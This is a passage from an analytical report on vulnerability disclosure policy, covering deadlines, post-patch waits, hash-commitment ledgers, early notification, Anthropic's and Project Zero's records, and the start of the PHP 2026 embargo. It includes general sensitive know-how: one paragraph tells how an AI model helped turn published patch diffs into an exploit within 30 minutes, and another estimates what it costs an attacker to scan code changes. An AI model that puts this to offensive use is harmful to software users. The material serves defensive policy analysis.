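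Severity becomes a reason to vary the deadline if it also affects how quickly people find or fix the weakness. The small amount of evidence on how quickly people find weaknesses favours neither policy. Bugcrowd, a bounty company, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing rediscovery rates of 16.9% for its most severe class, 28.1% for the second and 25.8% for the third. If rediscovery were the only concern, less severe weaknesses should have the shorter deadline, which is the reverse of Anthropic's rule. But bounty hunters may search differently from attackers, who have more reason to look for severe weaknesses.

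The better argument for Anthropic's rule is that a maintainer with ten reports and time for five can repair the serious ones first and use the extra 15 days for the others. Those days add less than one percentage point of risk if the chance of rediscovery is 20% a year, but about 15 points at a rate of one rediscovery a month. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer could gain time by rating a problem lower.

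A single deadline is simple and suits Project Zero, whose reports are all meant to be serious and mostly go to large companies. Two deadlines suit Anthropic, which reports weaknesses of every severity to hundreds of open-source projects. A contest that does the same would probably also do better with two.

### Whether details should wait after a patch

In 2020, Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 whether or not a fix had come earlier. The team reasoned that vendors who wanted to give users more time to update would release patches sooner. Willis (2021), writing for the team, reported no significant shift in how long vendors took, and vendors kept complaining that details appeared before most users had installed the patch. The team responded with the 30-day wait.

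Full 90 is essentially the 2020 rule again, but the team's reasons are different. The team now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which it calls a reasonable though imperfect model of attackers' behavior. A patch shows attackers which code was wrong, so withholding the explanation may only give users a false sense of secrecy. The team had also spent a lot of time arguing with vendors over whether a bug counted as fixed, and under Full X the answer no longer affects the date.

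Anand's second case is the usual example. With a language model's help, he turned the published code changes for several fixes in React, a widely used tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The Decoder notes that such work used to take experienced specialists days. This was one attempt by a skilled person, and the exploit could only make a service unavailable. React is also open source, so anyone can read the changes line by line. A patch for a closed product takes more work to interpret, though AI helps with that too.

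Attackers could already study patches in 2021, as Project Zero said at the time, but AI now lets more people do it, and faster. The remaining argument for delaying publication is that some attackers do not study patches but would copy a finished explanation. Nobody has measured how many such attackers there are. Publishing sooner helps defenders who lack the time to analyse every patch, because they can use the details to check a fix, detect attacks and decide which updates are urgent.

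Anthropic shortened its wait from 45 days to 30 but kept one so that users have time to install the fix. Google's own policies differ, and its main bounty's automatic publication rule keeps a 30-day wait. The wait makes most sense where updates reach users slowly, as in the gap between suppliers and device makers that Willis described. Project Zero's 2026 list gives the date the first user's device was protected for only 11 of 57 closed reports, so even the team that wants to shrink this gap often can't tell how long it is.

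An organiser could publish without waiting when the results affect services that their owner updates centrally. For phones, routers and industrial equipment, a 30-day wait still seems sensible, with an immediate notice to users about which update matters and what they can switch off until it arrives.

### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Before setting the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. They worried most that a sudden change would expose unfixed weaknesses to attackers while vendors were still improving their repair process. They added that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by others, and that vendors that could not meet it might stop trying.

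The team answered the first worry by phasing the change in over more than a year. As for priorities, the team had already acknowledged on its older policy page that some vendors put its reports first, and argued that the problem would shrink as more finders set deadlines. That may be right when a vendor has enough staff to meet every deadline, but a vendor without enough staff will miss more of them. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' complaint fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline".

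This reply does not address a further difficulty. Project Zero used to defend publishing unfixed weaknesses partly because there were so few of them, and partly because turning a report into a real attack took considerable work. Both reasons are weaker now. At the 2026 pace, a 30-day deadline would have left 31 of 46 weaknesses unfixed on publication, compared with 60 in ten years in the older record. The team also says it made the change because AI has made exploits faster to write. The policy can still work, but only if vendors fix weaknesses much faster by January 2028.

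Volunteer maintainers are in a different position because nobody pays them to meet a deadline. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer-maintained projects had fixed all but one of the bugs the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, and that the other took 31.

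The team's list supports this, but the sample seems to be about ten reports, sent to the Linux kernel, the font library FreeType and the image library libheif. Half went to the kernel, which has far more developers than most open-source projects.

The patch rate on Anthropic's public dashboard is less encouraging. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12%. The total includes very recent reports, so 12% is not the share fixed by a deadline. More than half of the reports also had no outside check and may include false alarms. Even so, many maintainers are clearly behind. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines, it also gave maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day deadline.

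For an overloaded project, the length of the embargo matters less than the number of reports. Suppose a project receives 20 valid reports a month and can fix ten, in order of arrival. The backlog grows by ten a month, so a report that arrives after one month waits about a month for its fix, and one that arrives after three months waits about three. New reports start to miss a 30-day deadline after the first month and a 90-day deadline after the third, so the longer embargo only delays the missed deadlines by two months.

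Fewer reports at a time, or more people to handle them, would help such a project. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer before sending many findings, and that it includes a suggested patch where it can. A contest organiser with 40 findings in one small library could also agree on a pace, sending the ten most serious first and starting the embargo on the others only when it sends them. Others could rediscover the unsent findings in the meantime, so this is safer for weaknesses that few entrants found.

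## Running an embargo from first report to publication

After choosing a deadline, the finder still has to get the report to someone who can act on it, and the fix has to reach users. The steps below mostly follow Anthropic's policy for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software, using the time periods that apply from January 2027. A contest organiser with real vulnerabilities to report, as DARPA had, needs to follow the same steps.

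### Confirming the finding

Someone other than the finder should first reproduce the weakness on a current version of the software, as Ada Logics did after the AI Cyber Challenge. A maintainer who receives a few reports they cannot reproduce may stop trying to reproduce new ones.

Anthropic passes candidate findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, judge its severity and write the report. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% of those. That percentage slightly overstates the share of new bugs likely to be fixed, because it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

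Human review is also the slowest step. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of them had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but many are real bugs that Anthropic and its partners lack the capacity to report. The deadline starts when a bug is reported, so a confirmed bug still waiting in this queue has no deadline, and other people may find it in the meantime.

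Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed ones. Yet its policy describes reports as "generally" confirmed by a human researcher. Either Anthropic's own staff checked most of the 3,225, or there were many exceptions. Maintainers need to know which is true, because the new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not given a deadline for those. An organiser who sends unreviewed findings should label them and start the deadline only when someone confirms the weakness.

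A finder can also report the same bug twice. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its published total of reports after discovering that many duplicated its other findings. A contest in which seven teams search the same code will produce many duplicates, so the organiser should group findings by underlying cause before contacting anyone.

### Finding the contact and writing the report

Google Project Zero sends each report to the vendor or project responsible for writing the fix, usually through an official security address, and follows that project's documented process. A company that ships someone else's library usually has to wait for the library's maintainers to fix it. Posting the report on a public issue tracker ends the embargo immediately.

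A report sent to the wrong address usually gets no reply, though silence can have other causes. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's reports by 2 November, leaving 1,452 without a known reply. Some of those reports were only days old, and a busy maintainer may read a report without answering it. A finder who hears nothing can ask through a second channel who handles security, without including any technical details.

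If a maintainer has not replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and if that fails, it publishes on the original deadline. For a serious weakness, the coordinator has 15 days to find someone before the details are published. The previous policy escalated after 30 days of a 90-day embargo, which gave the coordinator 60 days. If the contact looks doubtful from the start, it makes sense to call the coordinator on the first day.

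A good report lets a stranger reproduce the result. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the company records for each finding, including the exact version of the code, the location of the bug, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a proof of concept (an input or small program that triggers it). Reporters can easily forget the version, but without it the maintainer may test newer code in which the bug has moved, fail to trigger it and close a valid report.

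Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI discovery. It also labels the origin of any patch it suggests and offers to help turn the patch into a proper fix. The labels help the maintainer decide what to check most carefully, since an AI-written patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong.

The tools people use to write reports and fixes may leak them. In a May 2026 message on Openwall, which hosts mailing lists for open-source security, a contributor worried that public AI services train on what users type into them, so embargoed details might later surface for someone else. The risk depends on each service's terms. It is easy to avoid by using only AI services that have agreed not to train on the material, and by asking the maintainer to do the same.

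### Stating the deadline and agreeing a pace

The first report should state the deadline. Project Zero's standard notice gave the number of days and explained what would happen if a fix came before the deadline and if none did. A calendar date with a time zone is clearer than a number of days. When Anthropic switched its dashboard from Pacific Time to UTC, some dates moved by a day.

Maintainers may feel that an outsider has no right to set their schedule. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells them that they decide what is in scope and the timeline. A disclosure deadline doesn't take away that authority, because it commits only the finder, but a volunteer may read it as an order. "We will publish on 31 March" is therefore better wording than "you must fix this by 31 March".

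Anthropic may extend the deadline by 14 days if the maintainer asks and is making progress towards a fix. Project Zero's former 14-day extension required the developer to commit to shipping the fix within that time. The older condition was better because a finder can check whether a fix ships by the promised date but has to take the maintainer's word about progress.

Anthropic's seven-day limit for weaknesses already under attack applies no matter how the maintainer rates the bug, and the company may allow seven more days. The policy does not specify when the seven days begin if the attacks start during an embargo. An organiser's own terms could start the seven days on the day it tells the maintainer about the attacks.

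The finder has to keep to the deadline too. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Some reports on serious bugs were still overdue in November. By contrast, Google had extended Project Zero's deadlines in ten of 2,103 cases by July 2025. The longest extension gave 216 days to Spectre and Meltdown, processor weaknesses that were unusually hard to repair. Extra time may have helped overloaded volunteers, but it gives the next maintainer less reason to believe the deadline.

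Anthropic does not apply the pace it agrees with maintainers to weaknesses that are under attack. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme whose engineers ask maintainers what help they want before looking for vulnerabilities. The engineers then check what they find and help with patches and testing. One of the first participants was curl, which had closed its bounty in January. A project that no longer wants to pay strangers for reports may still welcome a few checked reports from people who stay to help with repairs.

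If the pace is too fast, acknowledgements will rise while repairs lag behind, as they have on Anthropic's dashboard.

### Testing the fix and getting an identifier

Running the original proof of concept against the patched software is necessary but proves little, because Project Zero has several times received a first patch that was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. Under OpenAI's procedure for critical weaknesses, described below, AI models also look for ways around the patch and for related bugs elsewhere in the code.

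If the test turns up a variant, the finder and maintainer must decide whether to delay the fix until it covers the variant too. Releasing the first patch alone protects users from the reported bug but shows attackers where to look for the variant. Waiting is usually better if the variant has the same cause and fixing it takes only a few more days. If attacks have begun, the maintainer should release the first patch immediately.

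A fix can reveal the weakness it repairs. Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labeled as a security change. A maintainer who tests a repair in the project's public code may accidentally end the embargo, so the repair belongs in a private copy until release day.

Some vendors reply that the bug is not a vulnerability, or that they will not fix it. Under its rules until November 2026, Project Zero then published the report with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Publishing does no damage if the bug is harmless, as the vendor claims, and the prospect of it gives a vendor that is wrong a reason to look again. This argument for publishing is weaker when the vendor accepts the danger is real but no longer supports the product, although users who learn of the danger can at least switch to something else.

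The finder or maintainer should request a CVE ID while testing continues, so that the ID is ready for the release. Anthropic lets the maintainer decide whether to publish an advisory. By 2 November, its reports had led to 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, and some findings have both. Some maintainers had released a fix without any advisory, and users who install only security updates may skip such a fix.

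Counting CVE IDs can also give the wrong number of weaknesses. At least four findings on the dashboard have two IDs each. One of them, in the FreeBSD operating system, has two because it combines two bugs. For the other three, it is unclear from the dashboard whether the second ID is for a separate weakness or is a duplicate. Contest organisers should also check whether a finding is eligible for a CVE ID, because OpenAI's policy on assigning them to weaknesses in its own products excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

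### Who hears before the public

When many products contain the same vulnerable code, a patch from the original project may not protect all their users at once. A distributor may have to adapt it for an older release, and a hosting company may have to update thousands of servers. Early notification gives these organisations details of the vulnerability before the public release.

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI's post *Patch the Planet* proposed a five-stage process for handling critical weaknesses in widely used software. The proposal grew out of a two-month effort to repair two vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind many websites. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes the stages.

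| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the weakness, assess its impact, build and test the fix |
| 2 | Affected organisations that can protect others, such as distributors, hosting providers and security vendors | Adapt the fix to older releases, test mitigations, write filters that block attacks |
| 3 | Governments; for PHP, White House offices, the US cyber agency CISA and international partners | Join the response |
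| 4 | More distributors, providers and operators | Prepare, once the plans for the fix and disclosure have settled |
| 5 | Everyone, after the patch ships | Operators install it, with published guidance and continuing help from the responders |

OpenAI proposes three criteria for early access: an organisation's role in protecting other people, the time its preparations would take, and its ability to keep sensitive details safe. Similar organisations should get equal treatment, and the maintainers have the last word.

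Each participant receives only what its job requires. Some get network logs with signs of an attack, and others get a working exploit. A company that writes filters, for example, needs to know what hostile traffic looks like, while a distributor mainly needs the patch.

The participants reconsider the timetable if attackers start using the weakness, details leak, a public patch reveals the weakness, or slow repairs increase the risk to users. The plan does not set the length of the early-access period. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators for advice on how long it should be and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

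By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, even organisations affected by the weakness, and it asks vendors not to pass them on unnecessarily. The team says it has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks, slow the release of patches, and include some organisations but not others without consistent criteria. It gives no figures for these observations.

OpenAI's criteria only partly address the complaint about inconsistency. Each project's maintainers will apply them differently, so a hosting company might get early notice about one library but not another.

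The proposal does less to prevent leaks. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking during the embargo. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100, it is about 63%. OpenAI's order therefore makes sense, because the largest group joins last and has the least time to leak. In the PHP case, early disclosures on 20 October still brought the release forward by a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

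The complaint about delay is also plausible, because the release may be postponed whenever a recipient needs more time. The PHP repair took 71 days, from the discovery of an exploitable weakness on 11 August to the release on 21 October. OpenAI said it took that long because the repair required major changes to PHP's engine, so early notification was probably not the main cause. But a strict 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September. Anthropic's policy would have allowed an exception, because it lets the company adjust the deadline for unusually complex repairs.

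Project Zero instead gives everyone the same limited information. Since July 2025 it has published the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of each report, as Willis announced. The team hopes this will help companies that build on a vendor's code to coordinate with the vendor. These companies all get the information on the same day, but it isn't enough for them to adapt a patch.

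The two organisations also disagree about how much a short notice reveals. Project Zero argues that announcing a vulnerability in Android's media server does not materially help an attacker, because all complex software has vulnerabilities. OpenAI warns, "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability." Project Zero is probably right about a product as large as Android. But naming a small library narrows the search a great deal, and the search can be cheap. Chin and colleagues spent at most $50 per project on AI models when they searched open-source code for bugs.

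Early notification therefore seems worth the risk when the recipients can protect people whom the patch alone will not reach in time. That was true of PHP, which many companies run on their own servers. It is rarely true of a phone app or web service whose owner can update every copy, so usually nobody outside the repair team needs the details.

### When many vendors are affected

A finder who sees a problem in one AI system seldom checks whether competing systems share it, according to Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (*CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). A coordinator can check the whole market and spare the finder from negotiating with each company separately.

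CERT/CC, which is part of the institute, takes reports through an online platform called VINCE. Its staff review each report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build products from other companies' components). They can also issue CVE IDs and publish vulnerability notes, which alert vendors and users outside the private discussions.

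The hardest part is usually getting vendors to agree on a common date for releasing their fixes. Suppose eight vendors use the same vulnerable component. Seven can release a fix on day 25, but the eighth needs until day 50. If the seven go ahead, their patches show attackers how to attack the eighth vendor's customers. If they wait, their own customers spend 25 more days exposed to anyone who rediscovers the weakness. A coordinator can propose a date and suggest a workaround for the slow vendor, but cannot make anyone comply. The best date depends partly on how many people each option would expose, so the coordinator should ask every vendor early how many users it has and how quickly they install updates.

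Coordination has failed when a vendor learns from a competitor's patch that its own product is vulnerable. When a weakness affects many projects, Anthropic aims to inform every maintainer before publication, but its policy sets no separate period for doing so.

### Publishing the notice, then the details

Many finders publish in two steps. When the patch is released, they publish a notice listing the vulnerable versions, the severity of the weakness and what to install. They later publish an article explaining how the weakness works, with the proof of concept.

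Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. It may shorten the wait if the details are already public or would help defenders against current attacks, or lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install or affects a very large number of systems.

The policy is less clear about the first step. Anthropic promises to publish "details" at the deadline or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, and "full technical details" 30 days after the patch. VulnCheck complained in June that an earlier version contradicted itself. The two promises are compatible if "details" means only a short notice, but the policy defines neither term. It also does not specify how much Anthropic will publish if the deadline passes without a patch, because the 30-day wait starts only when a patch exists.

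An organiser can use the first report to list what each publication will contain. If there is no fix by the deadline, the notice should at least describe a workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. The parties should also agree on the hour of publication, so that one company's blog post does not appear before the patch.

### A finding reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose a contest reveals a serious weakness in an open-source library for reading compressed files. The organiser follows Anthropic's disclosure periods, and the maintainer agrees that the severity is high.

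| Date in 2027 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | −7 | An entrant's program crashes the library |
| 26 February | −3 | A second person reproduces the crash on the current version |
| 1 March | 0 | The organiser reports it privately, includes a possible patch and states that it will publish on 31 March |
| 4 March | 3 | The maintainer replies, so the organiser does not need a coordinator on 16 March |
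| 24 March | 23 | The first patch stops the original crash, but testing finds a variant that still works |
| 26 March | 25 | The maintainer asks for more time and promises a release on 12 April; the organiser moves the deadline to 14 April |
| 29 March | 28 | The maintainer obtains a CVE ID |
| 7 April | 37 | Two distributors receive the corrected patch in confidence so that they can adapt it |
| 12 April | 42 | The maintainer and distributors release the fix, and the organiser publishes a short notice |
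| 12 May | 72 | The organiser publishes the full explanation and the proof of concept |

If the maintainer had missed 14 April, the organiser would have published a notice that day with a workaround. If the maintainer had rated the severity as medium, the original deadline would have been 15 April, and the release on 12 April would have needed no extension.

If attacks had started on 20 March, the plan would have changed more. The organiser would have aimed for a patch or mitigation within a week, by 27 March, or by 3 April with the extra week. The incomplete patch of 24 March would have been worth releasing, along with advice not to open compressed files from strangers until the variant was fixed.

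Under the 60-day rule in force by then, Project Zero would have published the full details of the same report on 30 April, giving users 18 days to install the fix instead of 30. Under the 30-day rule that starts in January 2028, it would have published the details 12 days before the fix.

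## Recording a finding publicly without revealing it

In the example above, the public hears nothing about the compression library until 12 April, six weeks after the report. Before then, the organiser could drop an embarrassing finding, tone down its description or change the report date, and outsiders would probably never notice. Even when the organiser is honest, readers have to take its totals on trust. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) made this complaint about Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with its Claude models. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was refusing to release details and just saying "trust us".

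A public record made during the embargo reduces how much readers must take on trust. Anthropic posts a cryptographic hash of each unpublished finding, which lets readers check later that the text has not changed. Project Zero names the affected product but keeps the vulnerability secret.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a very different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code, or to recover an unknown text from its code except by guessing.

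An organiser can use this to commit to a report without showing it:

1. Write the full report and save it as a file.
2. Run the file through the hash function and post the code where other people will keep dated copies.
3. Keep the file private and unchanged until the embargo ends.
4. Publish the file, so that anyone can hash it and compare the result with the posted code.

If the codes match, the text has not changed since the organiser posted the first code. Any edit, such as changing "critical" to "low" or adding a single space, will make the codes differ.

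A match between a file and its published code does not prove that the finding is real. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues posted more than a dozen codes in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* for vulnerabilities and exploits that they could not yet describe. They acknowledged that the files behind the codes "could be empty". Because a code alone does not force anyone to reveal the file, they also promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the weakness.

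An organiser could also cheat by posting hashes of ten different predictions and later publishing only the one that came true. Readers can guard against this by checking that every posted hash is eventually followed by the published text or an explanation, but they still can't detect a finding that the organiser never hashed.

### Why short texts need a random addition

Suppose an organiser runs a contest with nine models and publishes the hash of the sentence "Model 7 had the most successful attacks". Anyone who guesses the wording can hash all nine versions and see which one matches the published hash. A longer text is no safer if it follows a predictable form. With 680 possible projects, 50 types of bug and four severity levels, there are only 136,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a second.

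To prevent guessing, the organiser should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion a second would need around 10^19 years to try them all. The organiser should use a new number for each finding, keep it secret during the embargo and publish it with the text. If the organiser loses the number, nobody can check the commitment.

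Anthropic's hashed files do not seem to include a random number. *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) shows the complete file for a bug in c-blosc2, a compression library. The hardest parts to guess are the exact wording, the creation time to the second and the last eight characters of the identifier. If those characters are random and come from a set of 32, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities. An attacker who knew everything except those characters and the second of the day would need about three years at a billion guesses a second. The entry is probably safe, but a random number would have protected it even if the wording were easy to guess.

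### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic opened its public ledger on 22 May 2026. Each entry is a 128-character SHA-3-512 hash of a file about one finding. The file has fields for the severity ratings, the other details Anthropic records, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic fixes the order of the fields and the spacing so that everyone who hashes the same information gets the same result.

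| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the report to the maintainer | Code and commitment date |
| After the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project and type of bug, with a link to the hashed file |
| Withdrawn before Anthropic reveals it | Code and commitment date, struck through and marked as withdrawn |
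| Withdrawn after Anthropic reveals it | Usually the full entry, with the date of withdrawal and, where recorded, the reason |

Anthropic says it never removes a code. It may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because somebody already knew about the bug, or because an edit to the file produced a new code and a new entry. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, outsiders can see the withdrawal but cannot check the reason for it.

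The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its codes. In May, Anthropic wrote that people could use the ledger to prove a finding's commitment date. It now warns on the page that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. The commitment date for c-blosc2 is 9 April, six weeks before the ledger opened. Outsiders can rely only on the date of the first public copy.

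The c-blosc2 commitment also proves very little. The library's maintainers had released a patch on 27 March, 13 days before the stated commitment date. The hashed file contains a one-sentence description, but its fields for location, technical details and reproduction steps are empty. An organiser who wants to use a commitment to settle later disputes should fill in those fields before hashing.

### What the counts measure

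Anthropic publishes totals on a dashboard beside the ledger. The main figures for 2 November 2026 measure quite different things.

| Figure | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, before anyone checks them |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 | Codes posted, including those for duplicates and withdrawn findings |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent privately to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check |
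| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported findings for which the original project has since released a fix |

Anthropic calls the 5,087 reports "disclosed", although it has not made most of them public. The count of 629 patches is the best measure of repairs among these figures, but it does not show how many users have installed the fixes.

### VulnCheck's review

In VulnCheck's critical review *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates had grown by 11,813.

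The two counts of fixes differ because Garrity counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas the dashboard counts every reported finding that a maintainer has patched, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*. The ledger seems to mark an entry as fixed only when Anthropic reveals it, which normally happens 45 days after the patch under the policy for reports made before 2027. The newest fixes would therefore be missing from Garrity's count.

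This delay explains only part of the gap. When Garrity (2026) reviewed the dashboard on 8 September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, it already listed 421 patched findings. All of those patches were more than 45 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic can extend the delay for some findings, but slow record-keeping is at least as likely to explain the other 200 or so. For the number of bugs maintainers have fixed, 629 is a better estimate than 217, which is closer to the number outsiders can check in the ledger.

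Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) divides the ledger's 7,349 entries into 217 fixed, 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The fixed and reported entries total 5,083, four fewer than the number of reports on the dashboard.

Some of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading. Most of the ledger's 7,349 entries reveal neither the project nor the bug, though Garrity describes them all as public. A "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own, but he treats the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same bugs while Anthropic waits. As of September, maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for his point.

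He has better grounds for doubting that the 94.2% rate of confirmed findings applies to the whole programme, since it covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed. According to VulnCheck, the curl project had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is heavily tested and may not be typical, but its results show why the rate should not be applied to unreviewed reports.

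Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. The notes it published before the review had already explained the duplicates. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic plans to publish the reports on overdue serious bugs on the dashboard when their 30 extra days run out. If it does, outsiders will be able to check many more entries.

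The ledger has already made useful criticism possible. It shows severity ratings from different sources, so in September Garrity calculated that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that a FreeBSD vulnerability Anthropic had publicised in April was missing. The dashboard now lists it.

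### Project Zero's public list

Project Zero's method needs no cryptography. About a week after reporting a weakness, it publicly lists the vendor, product, report date and deadline. The list opened on 29 July 2025. Its first six entries were two weaknesses in Microsoft Windows, one in a Dolby audio decoder and three in a Google product called BigWave, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week of reporting*.

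The list shows publicly which vendors are late, because the team moves a report to a separate table when its deadline passes without a fix. On 3 November 2026, most of the overdue reports were about Google's own products. Anthropic's ledger cannot put the same pressure on a vendor, because it hides the project's name until the disclosure window closes.

But the list does not commit Project Zero to the content of a report, so it could rewrite a description during the embargo without outsiders knowing. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Policy and Disclosure* (2025) compared the list to an old habit among researchers, who would announce a bug in a named product and post a hash of their report. The announcement told outsiders which product was affected, and the hash let them check, once the report was published, that it had not changed.

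Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, worried that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The entries about Google's own products partly answer the second concern, but 33 of the 44 open reports still within their deadline on Google Project Zero's (2026) list concerned Apple. A reader could easily conclude that Apple's software is unusually weak, when the number may only reflect which products the team was examining.

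### Does naming a small project help attackers?

The most specific objection in the Hacker News discussion concerned libpng, a library that reads PNG images. Between 1 May and 29 July 2025, its developers made 41 changes to the main public code, and at least 25 of those left the program itself unchanged. If Project Zero had listed a libpng vulnerability on 1 May, an attacker looking for the fix would have had at most 16 changes to read.

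How much a project's name helps an attacker depends on the cost of reading code changes. Suppose an attacker follows 1,000 projects of libpng's size, and an AI model can examine one change for ten cents. Reading all 16,000 changes costs $1,600, while reading only libpng's 16 costs $1.60. That saving matters little to a well-funded attacker, though knowing the name also leaves far fewer false leads to investigate. An attacker with a small budget might search only if they know the name.

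An attacker can also search the unfixed code. In March 2025 a well-known blogger warned people to stop running atop, a Linux monitoring tool, without at first explaining why. Bismuth, a company with an AI bug scanner, said its tool took ten minutes to find a bug that matched her description. Commenters recalled that the warning led to baseless accusations and harassment of atop's developers, a harm to volunteers that can occur even if no attacker finds anything.

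Willis answered the general worry by calling the list "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team withholds anything it believes would materially help someone find the weakness. But in libpng's case, the name alone lets an attacker skip almost all the code they might otherwise have to read.

The 2026 list suggests the danger varies even among small projects. The font library FreeType fixed all four reported bugs within four days, probably before the list named it. The image library libheif took 20 days, so its name may have been public for about two weeks before the fix. Two reports about the video library openh264 had been open for 26 days on 3 November. There seems to be no published evidence on whether attackers have used the list to find any of these bugs.

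Early notice helps some users. One commenter pointed out that a company could block internet access to a listed product until a fix arrived. That is rarely possible with an image library built into other programs. For small libraries, the risk seems greater than the benefit, so an organiser should withhold the library's name until the fix is out.

### Using either method in a competition

A contest organiser could post a hash for every successful attack on closing day, along with the total number of attacks. Separate hashes are better than one for the whole archive because they let the organiser publish some attacks and withhold others. Each entrant should receive a copy of their own file and the random number used in its hash, so they can check that the organiser included their work. Independent researchers who see the withheld attacks under an agreement can recompute the hashes to confirm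 that the files match those recorded on closing day.

The codes would not show that an attack worked, so someone outside the organisation would still need to rerun a sample of the attacks. The organiser should also deposit the list of codes with a body it does not control. That would establish the dates, which Anthropic's ledger does not.

A public list suits results about large commercial AI models. Every model in Gray Swan's 2026 contest was vulnerable, so attackers would learn almost nothing from a notice that a company received 40 working attacks on 8 March and that the organiser will publish them a year later. But customers could see how long the company has had to act. For a weakness in a small open-source library, the organiser could first post only the hash, then add the project's name when the maintainer releases a fix or the deadline expires.

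## How embargoes break down

An embargo can end early if someone who was told in advance leaks the weakness, another researcher finds it, a public fix shows where it is, or one party publishes before the others. It can also end because a project has more reports than it can handle in private. Most of these problems affected the PHP embargo of October 2026.

### PHP, October 2026

Two vulnerabilities in PHP could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing something else. Nobody knew how an attacker might use it. Each proposed fix risked breaking existing software or creating a new problem. The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one, and the foundation calls the resulting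 delay "a structural failure".

The problem became urgent in August 2026. Most of the entries below come from the foundation's account, which Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises. Two others come from an Amazon statement, which Richter quotes in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
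| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
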